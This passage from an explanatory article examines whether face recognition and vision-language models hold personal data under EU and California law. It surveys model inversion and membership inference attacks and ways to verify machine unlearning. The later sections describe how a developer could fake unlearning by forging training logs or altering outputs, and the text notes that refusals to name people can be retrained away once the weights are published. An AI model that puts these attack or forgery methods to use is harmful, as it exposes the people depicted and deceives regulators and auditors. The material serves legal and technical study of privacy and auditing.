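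The EDPB and the Hamburg Commissioner disagree most directly about what attacks on a model prove. The Commissioner treats membership inference and model inversion as evidence of what a developer used in training, not of what the model stores. The EDPB lists both among the attacks that a developer should test. The Court of Justice has not settled the matter. The EDPB also expressly excluded the rules on special category data from its analysis. A regulator that found Marta's data in a model's weights would still have to decide whether the weights are also biometric data under Article 9.

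The EDPB's test also implies a different standard for unlearning, which a developer could meet by making Marta's data practically impossible to extract, even if the model still differed from one retrained without it. Conversely, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad warn in *Forget Me Not?* that a generative model can behave like a retrained one and still have traces that help somebody re-identify the person. They attribute part of the difficulty to deletion laws written for separate database records.

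### California's AB 1008

California's legislature approached the question by looking at what a model outputs. The bill AB 1008 amended the state's main privacy law to list the formats in which personal information can exist. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an early version listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks". Industry associations objected that weights are mathematical values that contain no personal data, and that companies would find it difficult or impossible to handle deletion requests.

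Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, compared a language model to a compressed file. She argued that if a business used a model to send a buyer personal information, the law should apply as if the business had sent a compressed spreadsheet. But she agreed to replace the bill's reference to weights with AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, still called the wording inaccurate and objected that the bill didn't define "AI systems". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*.

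The law's final wording is awkward to apply to face models. California treats a faceprint, a kind of template, as biometric information, and an open-set model computes an embedding for any face it receives. Read literally, the wording could cover a model that outputs an embedding of Marta even if the developer never trained it on her photographs. A narrower reading would require the information to come from the model itself, not from a picture the user supplies. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, also finds ambiguities in the law, which legislators wrote with generative AI in mind.

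Even the broad reading might not help Marta if she lived in California. The state's right to deletion covers information a business has collected from the consumer, and the developer took her photographs from a website. The bill originally also said that scraped information did not count as "publicly available" information, which the privacy law exempts. Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove that part, but the exemption already excluded biometric information collected without a person's knowledge.

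### Whether the answer depends on who has the model

The Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* suggests that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It gave some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people about the transfer. A lower court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice of the EU set the annulment aside in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

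In *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU held that opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them, but that coded data is not always personal data for the recipient, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). That depends on factors such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the GDPR defines personal data identically.

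If applied to face models, the ruling would help the arena more than the developer. The developer has Marta's labelled photographs and perhaps her direction in the final layer, so it may be able to connect something in the weights to her. The arena has only the model's backbone. Unlike Deloitte, though, it also has cameras and Marta's sign-up photographs, which it could use to test whether she was in the training data. It is doubtful that this amounts to identifying her from the weights, since the arena would have to start with her face.

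In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar idea to the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not automatically be personal data for everyone just because someone could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition should state what personal data is, "instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. A draft that the member states discussed in February 2026 dropped the change.

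*Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026) reported that Germany and Sweden still wanted a narrower definition of personal data in August, while Portugal wanted none. A September compromise kept the general definition but excluded coded data for an organisation that can't identify the person. The position member states adopted in October also keeps the definition and adds wording on coded data and on when a person is identifiable, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

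None of this is law as of early December 2026. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The package also contains an exemption for sensitive data in AI development. Under the Commission's original text, a developer that found such data in a model would have to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the model from disclosing it. The Commission therefore accepted that a model can contain sensitive data.

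### What attackers have recovered from face models

In model inversion, an attacker who has a person's name and access to a model tries to produce a picture of the person's face. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart demonstrated this in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). They used small classifiers trained on greyscale photographs of 40 people, and repeatedly adjusted an image to raise the classifier's confidence that it showed the chosen person. The pictures were blurry, but when crowd workers compared them with real photographs, the most skilled workers picked the right person up to 95 per cent of the time.

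The original method works poorly on deep networks, which can assign high confidence to images that look like noise. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) solved much of this problem with a generator trained on public photographs of other people, which restricts the search to realistic faces. *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) was the first to exceed 90 per cent success on a standard test with a classifier that identifies 1,000 celebrities.

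A reconstructed face counts as a success in that test if a second classifier, trained on the same celebrities, gives it the intended name. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that both classifiers give the intended name to some reconstructions that don't look like the person. When Ho and colleagues used multimodal AI models to compare the faces instead, they found many of these false successes, so the published rates overstate how often an attacker obtains a recognisable face.

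The genuine successes are still good evidence that a classifier contains information about individuals. The generator supplies realistic skin and hair, but it was not trained on images of the person under attack. An attacker who starts with only a name must therefore learn from the classifier what distinguishes that person's face from others. How much a classifier reveals also depends on how it was trained. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2024) showed that label smoothing, a common technique that softens the training labels, can make inversion easier, while a negative version of it makes inversion harder. The EDPB's test could therefore give different results for two classifiers trained on the same photographs.

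Membership inference recovers much less. The tester already has a photograph and learns only whether the developer trained the model on it, or on other photographs of the same person. *FACE-AUDITOR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports up to 99 per cent accuracy for recognition models that compare faces with a few reference pictures. The test doesn't require the exact training photographs, so Marta could use it with new pictures of herself.

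A positive result can be unreliable for a random member of the public even if the test was highly accurate in a balanced experiment. Suppose a test correctly flags 90 per cent of the 100,000 people in a training set and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. In a population of 400 million, it would flag 90,000 people correctly and about four million wrongly, so only about 2 per cent of positive results would be right. A positive result would be more reliable for Marta, who already knows her photographs were on a website from which developers collected faces.

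The false-positive rate is hard to establish because, as Zhang, Das and colleagues point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), a tester would need to know how the model would have behaved without the disputed data. Even a correct result shows only that training left a detectable effect. This supports the Hamburg Commissioner's distinction between using data and storing it, although an effect that somebody can link to Marta could still be information relating to her.

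### A classifier with a named output for each person

The evidence favours treating the office-door classifier as personal data. It outputs the names of the people it was trained on when someone shows it their faces, so it closely resembles the models that the EDPB considers never anonymous. It also falls within the ordinary meaning of AB 1008, and the employee-specific weights in its final layer meet the Hamburg Commissioner's own criterion of targeted association. Inversion may also let someone reconstruct a person's face from their name.

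A developer could replace the names with numbers and keep the key elsewhere. Under *EDPS v SRB*, a customer without the key might argue that "employee 117" identifies nobody. But if inversion produces a recognisable face for number 117, the customer could search for that face online. The most useful measurement would be how often people and an independently trained face matcher can use a reconstructed face to pick the employee out of a line-up of similar-looking strangers. The developer should report the result for the most exposed employee as well as the average, because the EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant for every person.

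### An embedding model without its training labels

The case that a model contains personal data is much weaker for an open-set model after the developer has deleted the temporary final layer. The model's ability to recognise Marta doesn't show that its weights contain anything about her, because the model also recognises people who were never in the training data.

Öztürk and colleagues found that identification was correct 90.2 per cent of the time for people in the training set and 74.4 per cent for people outside it. This gap alone is only weak evidence of whether a particular person was in the set. A tester who took each correct identification as a sign of membership, and tested equal numbers from each group, would be right about 58 per cent of the time, though better tests exist.

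Reconstructing a face from a template does not show that the model's weights contain personal data. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2018) reports reconstructions that, at a false-match rate of one in 1,000, matched the photographs the templates came from 95.2 per cent of the time and other photographs of the same people 58.05 per cent of the time. This is a strong reason to protect the arena's gallery. But the information about each person came from the template, and the same attack could work on someone whose photographs were never used in training.

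Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked the weights more directly in *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers*. Many networks store averages and other statistics of the features they computed during training. The attack compares a photograph's features with those statistics to judge whether the photograph was in the training set, then uses that judgement to guide a face generator. This shows that removing the final layer doesn't remove every trace of the training data. However, the attacker can't request Marta's face by name and might not know whose face the generator had produced.

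For a customer that has only the backbone, the current evidence is closer to the Hamburg position. The EDPB's test would still require the developer to show that extraction is very unlikely, which would be much harder for a developer that kept the labelled final layer. Researchers could resolve much of the doubt by running the reconstruction attack on the model and counting how many of the resulting faces match someone in the training set, and how many match someone in an equally large and similar group outside it. If 30 of 1,000 reconstructions matched people in the training set and 28 matched outsiders, the generator would probably have produced most of the matches by chance. If the figures were 300 and 28, the matching faces would have come largely from the weights. Repeating the attack on a model retrained without the matched people would provide a further check.

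### A vision-language model that connects faces with names

A vision-language model learns from pictures together with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses one network to compute embeddings of images and another to compute embeddings of text. Training brings each picture's embedding close to that of its caption. If many pictures of a person have captions with that person's name, the model can learn to connect the face with the name. A user can then compare a new photograph's embedding with those of several names and choose the closest. The text network in effect computes a template from each name, so the user doesn't need a gallery of reference photographs.

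Radford, Kim and colleagues tested this in the original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The model chose the right name for 59.2 per cent of celebrity photographs when given 100 names, and for 43.3 per cent when given 1,000. Guessing would have been right 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent of the time. Unlike the arena's embedding model, CLIP must have learned which name goes with which face from its training data, because the user supplies only a photograph and a list of names.

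*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek et al., 2024) turns this ability into a membership test. The tester gives the model several photographs of a person and many possible names. If the model consistently matches the photographs to the right name, the tester concludes that the person was in the training data. The method identified people in the training data with very high accuracy. It is also better evidence of stored data than ordinary membership inference, because it produces a name rather than only a yes or no.

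Newer models answer questions about pictures in full sentences, so they could disclose more than a name. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) paired 400 synthetic faces with invented private details and trained models to answer questions about them. Since these people don't exist, a model that gives the right details must have learned them from that training. All four unlearning methods they tested either left too much information behind or damaged the model's other abilities. Their benchmark, FIUBench, shows that such models can store private facts linked to a face, but not how often they do so after ordinary training on web pages.

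Developers often train these models to refuse requests to identify people. Refusals make ordinary users less likely to obtain a name, but they don't remove the connection between the face and the name from the weights. The EDPB similarly distinguishes measures that limit a model's answers from measures that prevent direct extraction. The difference matters most when the developer publishes the weights, because users can then retrain the model to stop refusing.

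For well-known people, the evidence favours the EDPB's view that a model can contain personal data even if nobody designed it to identify them. This case also fits AB 1008 more naturally than the others do. The Hamburg Commissioner could reply that the name is still made of shared tokens and that Marta's rights should apply to the output, but that is less convincing when the model reliably produces one full name from a photograph of one face.

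Marta isn't famous, so whether the model learned her name depends on how many photographs in the training data had her name beside them. Researchers could measure this by choosing private individuals whose named photographs appear once, ten times or a hundred times in a known training set, and showing new pictures of them to a version of the model that doesn't refuse to name people. They would then compare its accuracy on these people with its accuracy on people who never appear in the set. If the model did no better on people with forty named photographs than on people with none, Marta would have little reason to think it had learned her name.

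## Whether forgetting can be checked

Suppose the developer tells Marta that its model has forgotten her. She, the developer and a regulator could each try to check this, but they have access to different evidence.

### What each party can see

Marta can try the gate, but if it no longer opens for her, she can't tell whether the arena erased her template, raised its match threshold or bought a different model. Once her template is gone, she can't use the gate to learn anything about the developer's weights unless she enrols again, which would mean giving the arena the template she had asked it to erase.

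The developer has the photographs, the training records and both versions of the model, so it could run almost any test. It also has a reason to cheat, because actually unlearning the data takes computing time and may make the model less accurate.

What a regulator can check depends on the access it can obtain. According to *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, an outside auditor may be able to examine the final weights, the training logs, or the model's responses to queries. A dishonest company could tamper with all three, since it controls the training process. Clarifai certified its own deletions, so the public had only the company's statement that it had made them.

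### Membership inference as a test of unlearning

Choi and Na tested unlearning by membership inference, using an attacker that tried to distinguish forgotten photographs from photographs of people the model had never seen. If unlearning were perfect, the attacker would be right half the time.

The simplest tests apply the same rule to every image. A tester might decide that the office-door classifier was trained on any photograph if it gives the correct name a probability above 0.8. But some photographs are much harder to classify than others. Suppose classifiers that were never trained on a certain blurred photograph of an employee give her name a probability of about 0.20. If a classifier that has supposedly forgotten the photograph gives her name 0.57, the tester would conclude that it was never trained on the photograph, even though 0.57 is suspiciously high for that image.

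Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, therefore made a separate rule for each image:

1. The tester trains many models on random selections of the data. Some learn the image and then unlearn it, and others never see it.
2. For each model, the tester records the probability p of the right label and converts it to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
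3. The tester fits one bell curve to the results from the models that unlearned the image and another to the results from those that never saw it.
4. The tester calculates the same number for the model under test and finds the height of both curves at that point. The estimated probability that the model once learned the image is the height of the first curve divided by the sum of the two heights.

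Suppose the converted values for the blurred photograph average 0.4 in the models that unlearned it and −1.4 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The classifier's probability of 0.57 converts to about 0.3, so the tester would be more than 99 per cent sure that the classifier had once learned the photograph.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 models on everyday images and tested each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per model. Before unlearning, the best single-rule attack and the per-image attack were both right more than 78 per cent of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or a method that sets many weights to nearly zero, the single-rule attack was right less than 55 per cent of the time. The per-image attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large (eight to twelve percentage points if the single-rule attack's was four), so the single-rule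 attack alone makes unlearning look more successful than it was.

### Why average scores mislead

Even the per-image attack can give a reassuring average while some people remain exposed. Suppose a tester has 5,000 forgotten photographs, forty each of 125 people, and 5,000 photographs that the model never saw. The attack identifies all 200 photographs of five people with certainty and does no better than a coin toss on the other 9,800. It is right about

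200 + 9,800 / 2 = 5,100

times out of 10,000, or 51 per cent. Unlearning has failed completely for those five people, but the average is almost the same as if it had worked for everyone. A developer should therefore report the result for the most exposed person, and how many forgotten photographs the attack can identify while wrongly flagging very few others.

Hayes and colleagues found this kind of unevenness in practice. Every method they tested left some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. One reason is that images are forgotten at different speeds, but the developer stops the procedure for all of them at once. If it continues too long for an image, the model's error on that image becomes unusually large, which also makes the image easier to identify.

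Chance also affects the test's result. Hayes and colleagues prepared 100 models that had all unlearned the same image and differed only in the order of the training data. The attack was wrong about ten of them. A reassuring result for Marta on one finished model could therefore be luck, and she couldn't run the test herself without the developer's data and a lot of computing power.

### Passing a test without forgetting

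These tests assume that the company lets the tester see the model's real output. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) altered only the final answers of several image classifiers, including one trained on faces, and left the features computed inside them unchanged. On average, output-based tests then wrongly indicated that the model had forgotten 97.0 per cent of the time when the request was to forget a whole class or person, and 97.7 per cent when it was to forget individual images.

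In the version for individual images, the system recognised the exact images in the request and replaced its answers for them. A tester could avoid this by using new photographs, but membership inference needs the photographs used in training, and the developer knows which ones those are.

### Why the final weights can't prove unlearning

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a regulator can't avoid this problem by examining the weights directly, because different training data can produce the same weights.

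Training software calculates a change to the weights for each photograph in a batch, then applies the average. Suppose a model has one weight and each batch contains two photographs. Marta's photograph would raise the weight by 0.2 and a stranger's by 0.4, so the weight rises by 0.3. Two other photographs that would raise it by 0.1 and 0.5 have the same effect. Someone who sees only the new weight can't tell which pair the developer used.

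A dishonest developer could use this to forge a training log. The developer would keep the old model, find every step that used Marta's photographs, and replace the batch in the log with one that has nearly the same effect. An auditor who repeated the steps would get weights very close to the recorded ones, and would have to accept small differences because computers round numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues tested such substitutions on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights from the repeated step were about a millionth away from the recorded ones.

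They conclude that a company can show only that it followed a suitable procedure, and that outsiders must be able to audit that procedure. This fits the formal definition of unlearning, which compares procedures rather than individual sets of weights.

### How much a forger can keep

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, tried to get past two kinds of check. In one, the auditor repeats the steps in a log of the retraining. In the other, people plant specially marked images in the training data, ask for their deletion, and test whether the model still reacts to the mark. Marta could hardly use the second check, because she would have had to mark her photographs before the developer collected them.

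The first method retrains the model without the deleted images but chooses batches that imitate their effect. It passes both checks. Its models passed the planted-image check with a probability of at least 0.997, practically the same as honestly retrained models. The second method edits the original training log, which is much faster. It can pass the first check if the auditor tolerates small errors, but it almost always fails the planted-image check.

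It is less clear that the first method, which passes both checks, keeps much information. On a set of everyday images, the original model scored 100 per cent on the images to be deleted, and an honestly retrained model scored 83.6 per cent. The first method scored 82.4 or 83.8 per cent, depending on how it chose the batches, so by this measure it forgot roughly as much as honest retraining did. The second method, which the planted images exposed, still scored 100 per cent, so in this experiment it clearly kept the information.

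Later work also suggests that forging a log is harder than it first appeared. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) compared the errors from forged steps with the rounding errors from honest repetition. The forged errors were consistently several orders of magnitude larger when the forger replaced every image in a batch, but with only one image replaced they were sometimes close to the honest errors and sometimes far larger. Marta's request is more like the single-image case, because her forty photographs are spread among four million and a batch would rarely contain more than one.

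Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare a suitable replacement is. If it must reproduce the original change in the weights to within a tolerance ε, the share of possible data that qualifies shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of values in each data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r were 10, making the tolerance 100 times stricter would reduce this limit by a factor of ten billion. A forger who wants a close match would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor could look for. The result assumes that the data is reasonably spread out, so it offers less protection if the collection contains near-copies. If a friend of Marta's uploaded the same picture, the developer could delete hers and train on the friend's copy with the same effect.

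### Cryptographic proof of retraining

Forgers must be able to choose the batches. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes that choice and requires the developer to prove that it retrained the model, using a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer could therefore prove that it had left out Marta's photographs without showing anyone the other photographs or the model's weights.

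First, the developer publishes a commitment to its training data, a code that fixes the contents without revealing them. It also keeps a list with a 1 for each photograph in use and a 0 for each deleted one. When Marta asks for erasure, the developer changes her forty entries to 0 and retrains. The software multiplies each photograph's effect by its entry, so her photographs have no effect. The developer then publishes a commitment to the new weights and a proof that they came from this calculation. In later rounds, a photograph counts only if both the old and new lists have a 1 for it, so the developer can't secretly restore hers.

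A publicly verifiable random procedure picks the batches. With 1,024 images, one of them deleted, and ten in each batch, this reduces a forger's options from about 3.3 × 10²³ possible batches to 103 in each pass through the data. Near-copies can still imitate a deleted photograph, so Wang and colleagues add a check that detects them. They leave open what to do when the check finds one, because it may belong to somebody who wants it kept.

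The time needed to produce proofs is still a serious obstacle. Wang and colleagues measured one training step on a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. With a batch of 50 samples, producing the proof took 0.94 seconds and checking it took 0.2 seconds. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so at 50 photographs a step, one pass through the four million photographs held by Marta's developer would take 80,000 steps and about 21 hours of proving, even for that tiny network. A face model can have more than 25 million weights. The method also covers only retraining, and Wang and colleagues leave proofs of approximate unlearning to future work.

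### What an outside auditor could do

An auditor could test the developer's unlearning method before anyone relies on it. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) set aside some batches of data, train a model on a random half of them together with the rest of the data, and have the method unlearn that half. The auditor then looks only at the unlearned model and guesses which of the set-aside batches it was trained on, skipping the doubtful ones. The auditor repeats this many times and converts the number of correct guesses into a minimum value for ε, the tolerance in the definition of unlearning.

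Two methods with mathematical guarantees got very low minimum values, so the audit found no evidence against their guarantees. Methods without guarantees, including gradient ascent and further training on the retain set, often got values above 50. At 50, some property of the model would be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely under one procedure as under the other. The experiments used everyday images and text, not faces. A low value doesn't prove that a method works, because a better guesser might get a higher value. The audit also doesn't show that the developer used the approved method for Marta.

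Zhou and colleagues' own remedy examines the particular model that the company submits. The auditor runs the original and unlearned models on the forgotten images and compares their internal features in four ways:

- which features respond most strongly;
- how far the whole list of features has turned, measured by the cosine;
- whether each image still has the same nearest neighbours;
- how close it remains to other images with the same label, relative to what is normal in that model.

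For example, if an image has ten nearest neighbours in each model and four appear in both lists, the two lists contain 16 different images. The overlap is 4/16, so the neighbour score is 0.75 on a scale where 1 means all the neighbours have changed. The auditor repeats the measurements on retained images, because any update moves some features. The model passes if at least two of the four measures changed clearly more for the forgotten images than chance would explain.

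This audit gave the right answer 98.9 per cent of the time for whole classes and 94.9 per cent for individual images. It also rejected more than 99 per cent of the models with altered answers. But it detects a change in how the model handles the forgotten images, which doesn't necessarily mean their influence has been removed. A model altered to scatter Marta's photographs would probably pass, even though the developer had trained it on her face again. The auditor must also be sure that the features come from the submitted model and that customers receive the same one.

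### How a deletion can expose people

Zhou and colleagues' audit requires both the old and the new model, and anybody who has both may learn something about the deleted person. A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a company publishes its average salary, which is £40,000 for 200 employees. One person leaves, and the average for the other 199 is £39,900. The person who left earned

200 × 40,000 − 199 × 39,900 = £59,900.

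Both averages are correct, and the second contains nothing about that person. But comparing the two leaks information about the person, as in the attack on SISA that Liu and colleagues describe. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that Bertran and colleagues (2024) and others have used differences between the original and unlearned models to infer or reconstruct deleted samples.

The developer could reduce the risk by handling many requests together, so that the difference between the two versions of the model doesn't come from one person's data alone, but Marta would have to wait longer. An auditor who receives both versions needs to keep them as secure as the photographs.

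Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who never asked to be forgotten. When Hayes and colleagues repeated their per-image attack on images the models were meant to keep, it was more successful after NegGrad+ than before on nearly 70 per cent of them. Many unlearning methods continue training on the retained data to repair the model, which can make it memorise that data more strongly. Öztürk and colleagues cite a study by Tsiolakis and others that also found that some methods improve the privacy of forgotten data at the expense of retained data. A developer who tests only the forgotten data would miss this harm.

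### Which test fits which promise

| What the company promises | Suitable test | Test that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| It has deleted Marta's records | Inspect the gallery, back-ups and training files | Seeing whether the gate opens |
| Her photographs no longer influence the weights | Compare the model's outputs for her training photographs with those of retrained models | Matching new photographs of her |
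| The model can't recognise her | Match new photographs from separate occasions at the operator's threshold | Checking whether the model can name her |
| The embeddings don't reveal her expression | Train new classifiers of several types on the embeddings | Trying only a linear classifier |

A model can pass the test for one promise and fail the test for another. For example, a retrained open-set model would pass the test for removed influence but probably fail the one for recognition.

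Most earlier studies of forgetting in face models used measures such as accuracy at naming people or the order of search results. Öztürk and colleagues believe their study was the first to test forgetting at a face recognition system's working threshold. An auditor should also try a looser threshold and an averaged template, since both made some forgotten people recognisable again in that study.

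Marta could take part in this test, because it needs only new photographs and access to the model's scores. The developer can't prepare for photographs it has never seen. However, one person can't easily supply enough of them. If she took ten photographs on different days, divided them into five separate pairs and found no matches, the true match rate could still be as high as 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, she would need about 300 separate pairs, or 600 photographs, also with no matches. Reusing each photograph in several pairs gives more comparisons, but they aren't independent.

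### What no current test can show

A successful attack proves that some trace of a person remains in the model. If the attack fails, a better one might still find a trace, and no current test can rule that out. Testing the new model also can't show that the developer has destroyed every copy of the old one. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limit, because it shows only how the developer made the new weights.

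The tests also depend on a complete list of Marta's photographs. If a stranger's holiday picture shows her in the background and the developer never linked it to her, that picture stays in the retain set. The developer could then retrain the model, prove that it did so correctly and pass every comparison, even though the new model was still trained on that picture.
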